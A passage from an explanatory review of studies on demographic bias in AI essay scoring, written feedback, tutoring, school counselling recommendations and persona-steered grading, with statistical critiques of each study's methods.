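Essays by non-native writers that GPT-4o correctly classifies as non-native probably contain more unusual English than those it misclassifies as native. Such differences could affect the score directly, even if the writer's identity plays no part in the grading. If the correctly classified essays were also weaker, score compression alone would raise their scores further above the human marks than those of the misclassified essays.

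The results for native speakers support this explanation. Those whom GPT-4o wrongly took for non-native also had larger scoring errors, 0.46 against 0.29. Either something in the writing affected both the guess and the score, or GPT-4o made the same guess while scoring, without stating it, and adjusted the mark. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. GPT-4o made its stated guess in a separate session, so that guess can't have influenced the score.

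GPT-4o's errors also differed on essays where it correctly guessed the writer's gender. They were about 0.3 points higher than on the other essays, and the increase was nearly the same for girls and boys, so there was no sign that the model favoured one gender. Perhaps essays that reveal the writer's gender are more personal, and GPT-4o and the human raters score personal writing differently.

The topics cause a further problem. Two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, where GPT-4o's errors were unusually high even for native speakers. Combining the topics therefore mixes the effect of language with the effect of the topic. The published coefficients make it possible to work out the gaps one topic at a time:

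| Topic | Non-native writers | Recognised minus unrecognised non-native writers | Recognised non-native minus recognised native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 | +0.11 | −0.21 |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 | −0.53 | −0.19 |
| Cell phones at school | 32 | +0.47 | +0.37 |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Community service | 32 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
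| Distance learning | 374 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
| All topics together | 561 | +0.34 | +0.42 |

The combined gap between recognised non-native and native writers is 0.42 points, which is larger than the gap on any single topic, and on three topics the gap is reversed. The distance learning topic gives the most reliable estimate because it has by far the most non-native writers. Its gap is 0.24 points, a little over half the combined gap.

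Researchers could better test whether recognizing the writer's first language affects the score by scoring each essay twice, once with that language stated as English and once with it stated as another language. They could test the effect of the English itself by changing the style while keeping the argument, as in the rewording experiments.

### The larger shortfall for Asian American students

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays. GPT-4o used the same guide as the human raters but had no information about the students. The Hechinger Report described their unpublished draft of June 2024. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, and the human raters' was 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters, a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students alike.

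Asian American students also had the highest human marks, and GPT-4o very rarely gave high marks to anyone. The humans awarded 732 sixes, while GPT-4o awarded three. GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 of the essays that humans had given a 5. Asian American students' larger loss could therefore come from score compression alone.

Here is an invented example with ten essays from each of two groups. The grader's mark depends only on the human mark, never on the group:

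| Human mark | Grader's mark | Loss | Essays from group A | Essays from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Group A's human average is 4.7 and group B's is 3.9. Group A loses (0 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 10 = 1.1 points on average, and group B loses (0 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Group A loses 0.4 points more only because humans gave it more fives and sixes. Comparing essays with the same human mark would show this, because both groups lose the same amount in each row. If the grader instead gave group A's fives a 3 and group B's fives a 4, the bias would show in the row for a human mark of 5.

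In the ETS figures, the Asian American average was 0.6 points above the average for all students, and the extra loss was about 0.2. Compression would produce that loss if each additional point from human raters raised GPT-4o's score by only two-thirds of a point. Compression that strong is quite plausible, given how rarely GPT-4o awarded a 6.

Compression explains the results for the other groups less well. According to a reader's comment on the article, GPT-4o's average was 77% of the human average for white students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. Since each group lost about 0.9 points, the human averages would be roughly 3.9 and 3.3. Compression should then have lowered white students' scores by about 0.2 points more than Black and Hispanic students' scores, but the losses were about the same. Rounding may hide part of the difference. Still, this gives some reason to check whether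 GPT-4o was too hard on Black and Hispanic students at equal human marks, which the focus on Asian American students leaves out.

The Asian American shortfall was not typical of earlier systems either. According to The Hechinger Report, an older ETS scoring engine tended to give test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did, and a 2021 system tended to do the same for Asian Americans' answers on a reading test.

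### Equal human marks are not quite equal work

Comparing essays that got the same human mark is much better than comparing group averages, but it slightly favours whichever group scores higher overall. Human marks are partly luck, and a high mark is more likely to be lucky if the essay comes from a lower-scoring group.

Suppose that a fifth of the variation in human marks within each group is random, and that the groups average 4 and 3. For an essay with a human mark of 5, the best estimate of the mark it deserves is a fifth of the way from 5 to the writer's group average, which is 4.8 for the first group and 4.6 for the second. A perfect grader that judged only the work would therefore mark the second group's essays 0.2 points lower, on average, than the first group's essays with the same human mark.

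Asian American students had the highest average, so a fair grader should give them slightly higher scores than other students with the same human marks. If it gives them lower scores instead, that would be strong evidence of bias. English learners tend to score lower, so slightly lower scores for them at equal human marks could arise without bias.

CSD has the same weakness, because it adjusts for the human mark. In the Monash experiment, CSD was 0.093 for writers whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, so compression that pulls all marks steadily towards the middle doesn't fully account for the gap. But the figure has no sign, so recognised non-native writers may have received more than their human marks and still less than native speakers with the same human marks.

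### English learners and null results

Other comparisons have found smaller gaps or none. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade about 5,200 school essays from a related collection, ASAP 2.0. The essays had not been published, so their marks could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. Although the prompt included a sample essay for each mark and the share of essays that had received it, GPT-4o gave no essay a 6.

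Burleigh and colleagues describe the bias as minimal, partly because the model's average scores for English learners and other students differed by only a third of a standard deviation. That gap doesn't measure bias, since a fair grader should reproduce real differences in the essays. Their comparison of human and model averages within each group is more informative. Those differences were small in every group, and not significant for Asian and Pacific Islander students, who had the largest shortfall in the ETS comparison. The graded examples may have helped the model score more like the human graders, but the two essay collections also differ.

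Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 541 essays about national parks or crabs by third- and fourth-graders, about 40% of whom were English learners. Raters scored each essay on six traits, for a total between 6 and 30. PEG, an older scoring engine trained on human marks, made significantly larger errors on English learners' total scores than on other students', but none of the three language models did when given five graded examples in the prompt.

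After adjustment for the human mark, learner status explained 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the models' errors on the total score. This effect was statistically significant but very small, and random error in the human marks could account for some of it. All the models also agreed less well with humans on learners' essays. For example, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.67 for learners and 0.74 for other children. A narrower range of marks among the learners would lower QWK even if the errors were the same size.

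The number of English learners' answers in the training data can also matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied systems trained to score science answers and found no bias against English learners when the data included about 30,000 or 1,000 of their answers, but possible problems with about 200. Scoring systems may therefore be least dependable for English learners in school districts that have few of them.

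*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared open and closed models on essays from a Cambridge English exam and found no significant difference in fairness by race or age. But its main comparison is between models, which could be equally unfair. It also divided the writers only into Asian and non-Asian, so opposite effects on, say, Japanese and Indian writers could have cancelled out.

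### Eleven first languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) makes a much finer comparison, across 11 first languages. After fine-tuning on 480 graded essays, Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each language. The published human marks are only low, medium or high, although the original raters used a scale of 1 to 5.

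The model placed 78% of essays in the same band as the human graders did, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70. It also compressed the marks, moving 42% of the low essays up to medium and 27% of the high essays down.

Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difference was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. It had a large effect on essays near the boundaries between bands. Of the essays that humans rated high, the model also rated 86% of the German speakers' essays high, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'.

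The model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high, even though the two groups had written almost the same number of training essays. The mix of first languages in the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't explain the difference.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that the rubric doesn't cover, or the European essays may really have been better within each band. A medium essay can have a human mark anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group with many high essays probably has more medium ones near 3.5. The pattern across languages fits this second explanation surprisingly well:

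| First language | Essays that humans rated high | Model's score relative to others in the same band, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The 11 language groups fall in almost the same order in both columns, with a Spearman's correlation of about 0.96. Hindi and Italian both rank where their human marks would put them, although only Italian is a European language. The model's scores seem to follow a group's overall level more closely than its region.

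A rough calculation suggests that bias explains some of the model's 0.33-point gap between European and East Asian writers in the medium band. If each group's human marks follow a bell curve, the published shares imply that the European writers in that band averaged only about 0.1 points more than the East Asian writers. If a fifth of the variation in the marks is luck, that could add another 0.1. Together these account for a bit more than half of the gap. The original half-point marks would allow a much firmer answer.

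There is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to Gemma. Gayed cites an earlier study of four of the same language groups in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers the most. But the Monash researchers cite a study of short essays in which GPT-4 showed no significant difference in bias by first language or gender.

### The human marks

All these comparisons treat human marks as correct, but raters make errors and may be biased. A second rater marked 57 of the children's essays in Huang and Wilson's sample. On the development of ideas, the two raters disagreed significantly more about English learners than about other children, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This result may not hold up with so few essays, but none of the three language models showed a significant gap of this kind on the development of ideas.

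The text a model receives can also differ from the one the human raters marked. Gemma rated only two of the 12,100 TOEFL essays high when humans had rated them low. Gayed read both and found them well organised and mostly fluent, but each broke off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen something missing from the surviving text, or the marks may be wrong.

The more serious problem is a bias that humans and models share. Raters who never see a student's name can still notice non-native phrasing, as can GPT-4o. If both take half a point off an essay's argument score because of that phrasing, the error $S-H$ is zero, and so is every fairness measure based on it.

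## Written feedback and school recommendations for a described student

A model can give two students the same mark and still treat them differently in its comments. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment on musical taste, Claude 3 Opus scored the rap listener and the classical listener almost equally but wrote simpler feedback to the rap listener. A school that audits only marks would miss this difference, as well as bias in recommendations about courses, colleges and discipline, which often involve no mark.

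Differences in comments are harder to measure than differences in marks. When Hardy submitted the astronaut story under two labels, ChatGPT listed nearly the same misspellings both times but called the errors "several" for the "White" student and "numerous" for the "Black" one. To tell such a difference from chance, researchers need many pairs of comments and a way to count what changed.

### Comments on the same 600 essays

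*Marked Pedagogies*, by Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University, tests how feedback changes when the prompt describes the student. It uses 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE. Half discuss whether a school should require community service, and half argue that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on specific passages in each essay. The basic prompt asked them to act as a middle school English teacher and give feedback that would "best address the student's needs". Twelve other versions each added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has a learning disability designation." The models wrote 31,200 sets of comments in total.

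The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common under one label. For race and gender, they compared each group with "White" or "male" students. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they compared the comments with those from the basic prompt.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "powerful" appears 60 times in 10,000 words of feedback to "Black" students and 20 times in 10,000 words to "White" students. The odds that a given word is "powerful" are 60 to 9,940 in the first set and 20 to 9,980 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 3. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.1. (A word three times as common in the second set would give −1.1, so the scale treats both directions alike.) Dividing by the standard error gives a z-score:

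$$z \approx \frac{\log(\text{odds}_1 / \text{odds}_2)}{\sqrt{1/60 + 1/20}} = \frac{1.1}{0.26} \approx 4.3$$

If the word had appeared only 6 and 2 times, the ratio would still be 3, but z would be 1.3, too low to rule out chance. The researchers kept words with a z-score beyond 1.96 and at least 30 occurrences, and adjusted the ratios so rare words did not produce extreme values. They then removed words about the essay topics and listed the top 20 that stood out in more than one model.

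A high z-score means that a difference is reliable, not that it is large. To measure size, the researchers calculated what share of the feedback came from each list of 20 words, ignoring common words like "the" and words about the topic. The shares below combine their published averages and estimated changes:

| Student description | Some of the 20 words | No description | With description | Contrasting description |
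|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | spelling, error, unclear, should | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high achievement) |
| English learner | language, vocabulary, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% | none |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% | none |
| Black | powerful, excellent, our, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | English, formal, cultural, family | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
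| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | let's, try, great, love | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

Feedback to "Black" students contained more praise than feedback to "White" students and fewer words such as "evidence", "claim", "unclear" and "grammar". The researchers conclude that the models withheld criticism, as some studies have found human teachers do with minority students. "Hispanic" students got more advice about formal English, although the prompt did not mention their English, and less about evidence and reasoning. In one comment, GPT-4o suggested that the writer give "family responsibilities" as an example of other important things to do.

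The gender effect was much smaller. The words typical of feedback to girls made up 6.7% of the words in comments for "female" students and 5.7% for "male" ones.

### How much the word counts establish

The researchers chose the words in each list because they were more common under a label, then measured the increase in the same comments. This guaranteed an increase and probably inflated its size somewhat. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from half of the essays and measuring their share in the other half. The same problem affects the finding that labels often changed the wording about ten times as much as the writer's real characteristics or the essay's real score did, since the researchers had picked words whose frequency changed with the label.

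The stereotyped words also depended on the topic. The lists from the two essay tasks shared 63% to 72% of their words for labels about learning needs and motivation, but only 24% to 38% for race and gender. The researchers note that many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. Still, leadership and family are more relevant to a letter about community service than to an essay about a hill on Mars.

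Word counts measure criticism only indirectly, because a model can request evidence without using the word, for example by calling a story powerful and requesting another example. It would help to have teachers rate the comments without knowing the label, or to count how many real weaknesses in each essay the model pointed out.

Names alone had weaker effects. Feedback to students with names associated with Black Americans, such as Lakisha, contained more words from the "Black" list. Names that were not male or not White also slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback to students with a learning disability or low motivation. These effects were inconsistent and often noisy.

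All four models date from 2024 or earlier. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that classroom tools commonly use them, but that the experiment did not include the newest models.

No student read the comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether students would have learned less from them. The argument for harm relies on research about human teachers, where the evidence for biased feedback is mixed. *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias* found that clinical examiners gave Asian and white medical students equally negative feedback on the same kinds of performance, and focused on the same areas.

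### Swapping "he" and "she"

The small gender effect in the Stanford experiment contrasts with a study accepted for a 2026 conference on AI in education. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) swapped male words for female ones in 300 school essays ("he" became "she") and did the reverse in another 300. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on both versions.

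The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the average distance between feedback on the original and the altered essays, then shuffled the two groups 5,000 times to see what distance chance would produce. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29. Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect in any model by the main distance measure. Running the original essays again produced almost no shift, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the result.

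Du and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as persistent gender bias, but the swapped words mostly refer to people in the essays, not to the writers. In their main example, a student writes about someone who wants to join the Seagoing Cowboys, and the altered version changes the name to "Seagoing Cowgirls". Feedback on that essay is bound to repeat the new name, which would change the feedback's embedding even if the advice were identical. A swap in a passing remark about someone's mother is less likely to show up in the feedback. If essays about cowboys were common in the male group, that could explain why swapping words in only one direction had an effect.

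The researchers argue that shuffling accounts for quoted text. But it can't if one group's feedback repeats "cowboys" and the other's repeats "cowgirls", because the test detects that difference. Changing the words back in the feedback before measuring the distance would show whether quoting affects the result.

They also tested stated identity by introducing the writer in the prompt as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. This changed the feedback from three models, with effects between John and Emily of 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. It had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models. Here too, the measure would show a difference if a model greeted the student by name, even if its advice stayed the same.

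According to the study, girls received more controlling feedback and boys more encouragement to make their own choices. If true, this would matter more than a shift in embeddings, but the claim is based on two models' comments, which were chosen from clusters that had already separated by gender. In GPT-4o mini's comments, the score for language that supports students' autonomy was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated. Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's, so this is weak evidence that the model restricted girls.

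### Tutoring conversations

Bias could also build up over a longer exchange. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini, teach mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated student. The student's prompt stayed the same, while the tutor's prompt stated the student's gender, income, immigration background or first language. Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave away answers, broke problems into steps, suggested a next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

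Zhao and colleagues report larger gaps for first language and immigration than for gender and income. On their measure, 0 means no difference and 1 means that every difference favours the same group, and they treat 0.10 as meaningful. GPT-5 mini, for example, averaged 0.21 for first language in physics.

These averages leave out plus and minus signs, so they do not show which students got better tutoring, and chance alone makes them greater than zero. If a tutor's conversations with the two groups differed on only 50 questions, an unbiased tutor would average about 0.13. GPT-5 mini's physics result could still reflect a real difference, but many of the smaller gaps may be noise.

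### Behaviour plans that differ by name

Recommendations can do more immediate harm than comments because a school may act on them. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which the non-profit Common Sense Media asked MagicSchool and Google Gemini for plans to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The group made the same request 50 times with names associated with white students and 50 times with names associated with Black students.

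The non-profit concluded that the plans for Black students were more punitive. For example, Gemini's plan for Annie included "consistent positive reinforcement", but positive reinforcement did not appear in its plan for Kareem. Two plans can't establish a pattern, and the size of the difference is unknown without a count of punitive measures in each group. Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat they could not replicate the result, although Google turned off its shortcut for behaviour plans while it did more testing.

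### Ten decisions by an AI school counsellor

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* allows only four answers to each question, which makes recommendations easier to count. Tomasz Adamczyk and colleagues told six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5 and two versions of DeepSeek 3.2.

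The cases covered ten decisions, including college plans, course placement, gifted programmes, discipline and absences, with three questions for each. Answers to one question, about life after graduation, could range from 1 (a job in the service industry) to 4 (a professional career). The researchers wrote ten versions of each case at each of nine levels of information, then changed only the description of the student. The 15 descriptions were "a student" with no stated identity, eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of income or class, and two immigrant backgrounds. This produced 40,500 answers per model and 243,000 in total.

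They measured bias as a group's average answer minus the average for "a student". These are some of the differences when the case contained nothing but the description and the decision:

| Student | Decision | Difference on the four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | Plans after graduation | −0.59 |
| Affluent | Plans after graduation | +0.39 |
| Low-income | College | −0.42 |
| Affluent | College | +0.47 |
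| African American, female | College | +0.37 |
| Asian, female | College | +0.36 |
| Immigrant family | Gifted programme | −0.34 |
| Asian, male | Meeting with parents | +0.46 |

Social class had the largest and most consistent effect. For planning life after graduation, the gap between rich and poor students was 0.98, or nearly one whole answer. The models also predicted that low-income and working-class parents would be less involved.

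Race had a less uniform effect. Asian students got consistently favourable answers about college and their parents' involvement. Hispanic boys got lower ratings for gifted programmes (−0.28) and extracurricular activities (−0.36). African American girls got higher ratings for college, which contrasts with research showing that teachers underestimate Black students.

The researchers attribute the higher ratings to overcorrection in training, but they compared them with ratings for "a student" with no stated identity, not for a White student. Mentioning any identity can raise a rating, as it did in several grading experiments. DeepSeek Reasoner, one of the two DeepSeek models, also rated White students well above the unlabelled student.

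When a case described the student in vaguely negative terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", adding nearly any identity raised the rating. African American boys gained 0.56 for gifted programmes, and Asian girls gained 0.62 for plans after graduation. Perhaps the models treated whatever background the prompt supplied as an excuse for poor work. That would favour students whose records state an identity over those whose records leave it blank.

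Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest class gaps, while GPT-5.2 on average treated 13 of the 14 groups about the same as the unlabelled student. That average covers several decisions and levels of information, so opposite effects may have cancelled out, but the result is still encouraging for a fairly recent model.

### When the model gets real performance data

Concrete information reduced most of the gaps. With vague descriptions, stating a student's identity moved the average rating by 0.19 points, up or down. With figures such as "GPA 2.8, attendance 88%" (GPA is grade point average, out of 4), it moved the rating by 0.07. The effect of social class fell from 0.31 with no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance, and the effect of race fell from 0.15 to 0.06. These figures include chance differences, so the remaining effect may be smaller.

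Some reduction in the gaps is almost automatic for students with very strong or very weak records. If a GPA of 3.8 earns every student the top answer, the ratings can't differ by identity. But the gaps were also small for students with average records, whose ratings could have moved in either direction. The models seem to have used identity as a substitute for missing information, as they may have done when choosing explanations from a label alone.

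Human teachers may do something similar. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) examined teachers' recommendations for which type of secondary education pupils should enter. Among pupils provisionally headed for vocational tracks, test scores led teachers to raise their recommendations more often for those from low-income families than for those from richer ones. According to the paper, this happened because the scores changed teachers' beliefs about low-income pupils more.

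Adding grades and attendance to the case did not remove every gap in the models' answers. When the case described a student in vaguely positive terms, the models blamed immigrant and working-class students more than the unlabelled student for a lack of effort, by 0.25 and 0.23 points. When the case gave average grades and attendance, they blamed these students less, by 0.30 and 0.29 points, so the bias changed direction but did not shrink. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated students with a stated identity 0.29 points higher on average, even when given their grades and attendance.

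A school that uses a model for such advice should therefore give it specific facts about the student's performance, and still check its answers. The school could submit the same records with and without the student's background and compare the recommendations. If including the background doesn't improve them, leaving it out is safer.

### Adapting to a student or to a stereotype

So far, any difference in how two students with the same work are treated has counted as possible bias. Many teachers would object that treating every student identically is bad teaching. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that AI fairness research has focused too much on identical treatment and too little on legitimate reasons to treat groups differently. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that ignoring real differences can lead to factual errors.

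The best-developed version of this argument in education is culturally relevant pedagogy, which treats students' cultural identities as strengths to build on. *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (2025) cites research linking this approach to better engagement, achievement and self-esteem. The case for adapting to learning needs is even stronger. A student with a learning disability may not be able to use a dense paragraph of advice that helps another student, so shorter comments could give both students a fairer chance.

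The feedback to an undescribed student isn't necessarily the right standard either. Tan told The Hechinger Report that it was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Giving "Black" students more encouragement might then be an improvement, and the unfairness would be that not everyone gets it. *Marked Pedagogies* accepts that adapting to identity can be better than ignoring it, if the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it.

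People who worry about stereotyping can accept all of this and still object to what the models do. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, points out that a good teacher adapts to each student they know, while a model applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label. A Hispanic student who has spoken English since birth gets reminders about formal English whether or not the essay shows a need for them.

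Adapting feedback to a described student can also mean giving less of other kinds of feedback. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Help with verb tenses is useful for English learners, but the models gave it partly in place of comments on evidence and argument.

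The same dispute arises over college advice. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the universities Mistral recommended to "low-class" students scored 41% lower on reputation than those it recommended to "high-class" students. Suggesting affordable universities to someone with little money is reasonable, but the paper notes that many prestigious universities offer scholarships, and students may not apply to universities missing from the list. A model could avoid the problem by listing the same universities for everyone and adding costs and financial aid.

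Models may not know enough about a culture to adapt material for it well, even when adaptation is the whole task. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), leading models adapted 60 mathematics word problems into seven languages. The models agreed on the replacement for a name, food or custom only a third of the time. Disagreement alone is not a sign of error, because several replacements can be equally good, but the models also assigned customs to the wrong region or culture.

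Much of the disagreement is about whether a teacher can learn something about the student's needs from the description that the work doesn't show. A race label rarely adds anything of this kind when the model has the essay, but a disability designation may, because a finished essay doesn't show how its writer reads long comments. A student's interests and background can matter too, but it is better to learn about them from the student than to have a model guess them from a label.

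The best evidence that automatic adaptation helps students comes from adapting to their performance. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 770 high school students in a five-month Python course in Taipei. All had the same chatbot tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order, and for the other half an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty based on their attempts and their conversations with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The trial did not test written feedback or identity labels, but it shows that software can personalise teaching based on what students do.

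Teachers can apply the same principle when they write a prompt. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher interviewed by Sparks, tells her writing tool that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* also recommends sharing students' learning needs with such tools, but advises against using them for behaviour or special education plans.

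The information has to be specific, because vague statements about performance can narrow feedback as much as identity labels do. In the Stanford experiment, models given the same essay concentrated on spelling and errors when the prompt said that the student did not meet academic standards, but suggested ways to deepen the argument when it said that the student exceeded them. A teacher who wants a weak writer to get help with arguments as well as spelling should ask for both.

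## Giving the grader a persona

A school or software company can give the model a persona as well as information about the student. For example, a tutoring product might use one model both to encourage struggling pupils and to mark their answers, and a setting that makes it a warmer tutor could also make it a more lenient grader. A grader persona can describe a character (strict, optimistic), a job (writing coach) or a demographic group. There is reasonable evidence about characters, some about jobs and very little about demographic groups.

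### Changing a grader's character from the inside

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) studied seven character traits and their opposites: evil and good, apathetic and empathetic, hallucinating (making things up) and factual, humorous and serious, impolite and polite, optimistic and pessimistic, and sycophantic and candid. None of these is a demographic trait, so the experiment can't show how a model given a female or Black persona would grade.

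The researchers used activation steering to give the grader a trait, rather than describing the trait in the grading prompt, because the effects of such descriptions depend heavily on their wording and order. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a second list of numbers to the activations at one layer.

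To find the list for "impolite", the researchers had the model answer 20 questions under instructions to be blunt and again under instructions to be polite, with five wordings of each instruction. They kept only the answers that GPT-4.1-mini rated at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for making sense. Then they averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference:

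$$\mathbf{v}_{t,l} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{i \in D_t^+} \mathbf{h}_l^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{j \in D_t^-} \mathbf{h}_l^{(j)}$$

$D_t^+$ is the set of answers that show trait $t$, $D_t^-$ is the set that show its opposite, and $\mathbf{h}_l^{(i)}$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over answer $i$. The result, $\mathbf{v}_{t,l}$, is the trait vector. While the model marked, the researchers added a multiple of this vector at a layer $l^*$ about halfway through the model:

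$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{l^*} = \mathbf{h}_{l^*} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{t,l^*}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 2 for the trait and −2 for its opposite. As an invented example with only two activations, suppose the impolite answers average (3, 1) and the polite ones (1, 2). The trait vector is the difference, (2, −1). Activations of (5, 5) then become (9, 3) in the impolite grader and (1, 7) in the polite one, while the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer stay the same.

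### Fifteen graders and fifteen kinds of student

The 15 grader settings were seven traits, each steered in two directions, and the model without steering. The researchers used the same settings to create the students, whereas the simulated classrooms had used prompts. Under each setting, three models each wrote ten answers to each of ten science and English questions for grades 8 to 10, giving 4,500 answers. Each model then marked all 4,500 under every grader setting, giving about 202,500 judgements.

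For each grader setting and kind of student, the researchers subtracted the unsteered grader's average mark from the steered grader's average mark for the same answers. These are the overall results on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Model | Average mark without steering | Most lenient setting | Harshest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | +0.029 (good) | −0.028 (impolite) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | +0.023 (optimistic) | −0.030 (humorous) |
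| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233 (good) | −0.101 (factual) |

On a three-mark question, the largest shift is less than a tenth of a mark in the Qwen models and 0.7 of a mark in gpt-oss-20b. But even without steering, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.235 less than Qwen3-4B on the same answers, so its most lenient persona made about as much difference as switching models. Sunkavalli found ordinary differences in severity of a similar size.

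In all three models, the evil and impolite graders were harsher and the good and optimistic ones more lenient. A trait's name doesn't always predict its effect, though. Humour made Qwen3-32B harsher than impoliteness did, and gpt-oss-20b became 0.142 more lenient when the researchers steered it towards hallucinating, perhaps because it overlooked more mistakes. The shifts in any two models correlated at only 0.50 to 0.57.

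Wu and Henriksson link the larger shifts in gpt-oss-20b to its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parts for each piece of text, while the Qwen models use all of theirs. One model of this type is too few to support that explanation. The researchers also used the same $\alpha$ throughout without scaling the trait vectors to a common length, so they may simply have steered gpt-oss-20b more strongly.

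Steering may also disrupt a model instead of changing its character. The answers Qwen3-4B wrote under the humorous setting scored 0.42 lower than its ordinary ones when GPT-5.2 marked them. Its answers also got worse under all seven opposites, including "serious" and "factual". Some contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. If steering the model in either direction makes its writing worse, it could also make its marking worse, which may explain some of the changes in severity. Steering the grader with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes from this disruption.

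### English, science and different learners

Personas affected marks in English 2.5 to 3 times as much as marks in science. With Qwen3-4B, the harshest and most lenient settings were 0.338 apart on a task about censorship, or about one mark out of three, but only 0.021 apart on a question about transport across cell membranes. Yet no setting moved this model's overall average by more than 0.03, so a persona that barely changes the average can still have a large effect on a particular question. Wu and Henriksson's explanation, which seems right, is that tight science rubrics leave little room for a persona to matter.

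Within each model, a persona made grading harsher or more lenient to a similar degree for all 15 kinds of student, so no kind was at a particular disadvantage. A harsh persona could still disadvantage some students when they answer different questions, because it would lower marks more for an English option than for a science one.

This result also gives limited reassurance about real classes, because the "students" were models with traits such as humour or apathy, and they had the marking rubric when they wrote. They did not represent girls, low-income students or English learners, and probably not typical weak students either. The researchers compared each persona with the unsteered grader rather than with human marks, so the experiment doesn't show which persona marked most accurately.

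### Strict and lenient personas in the prompt

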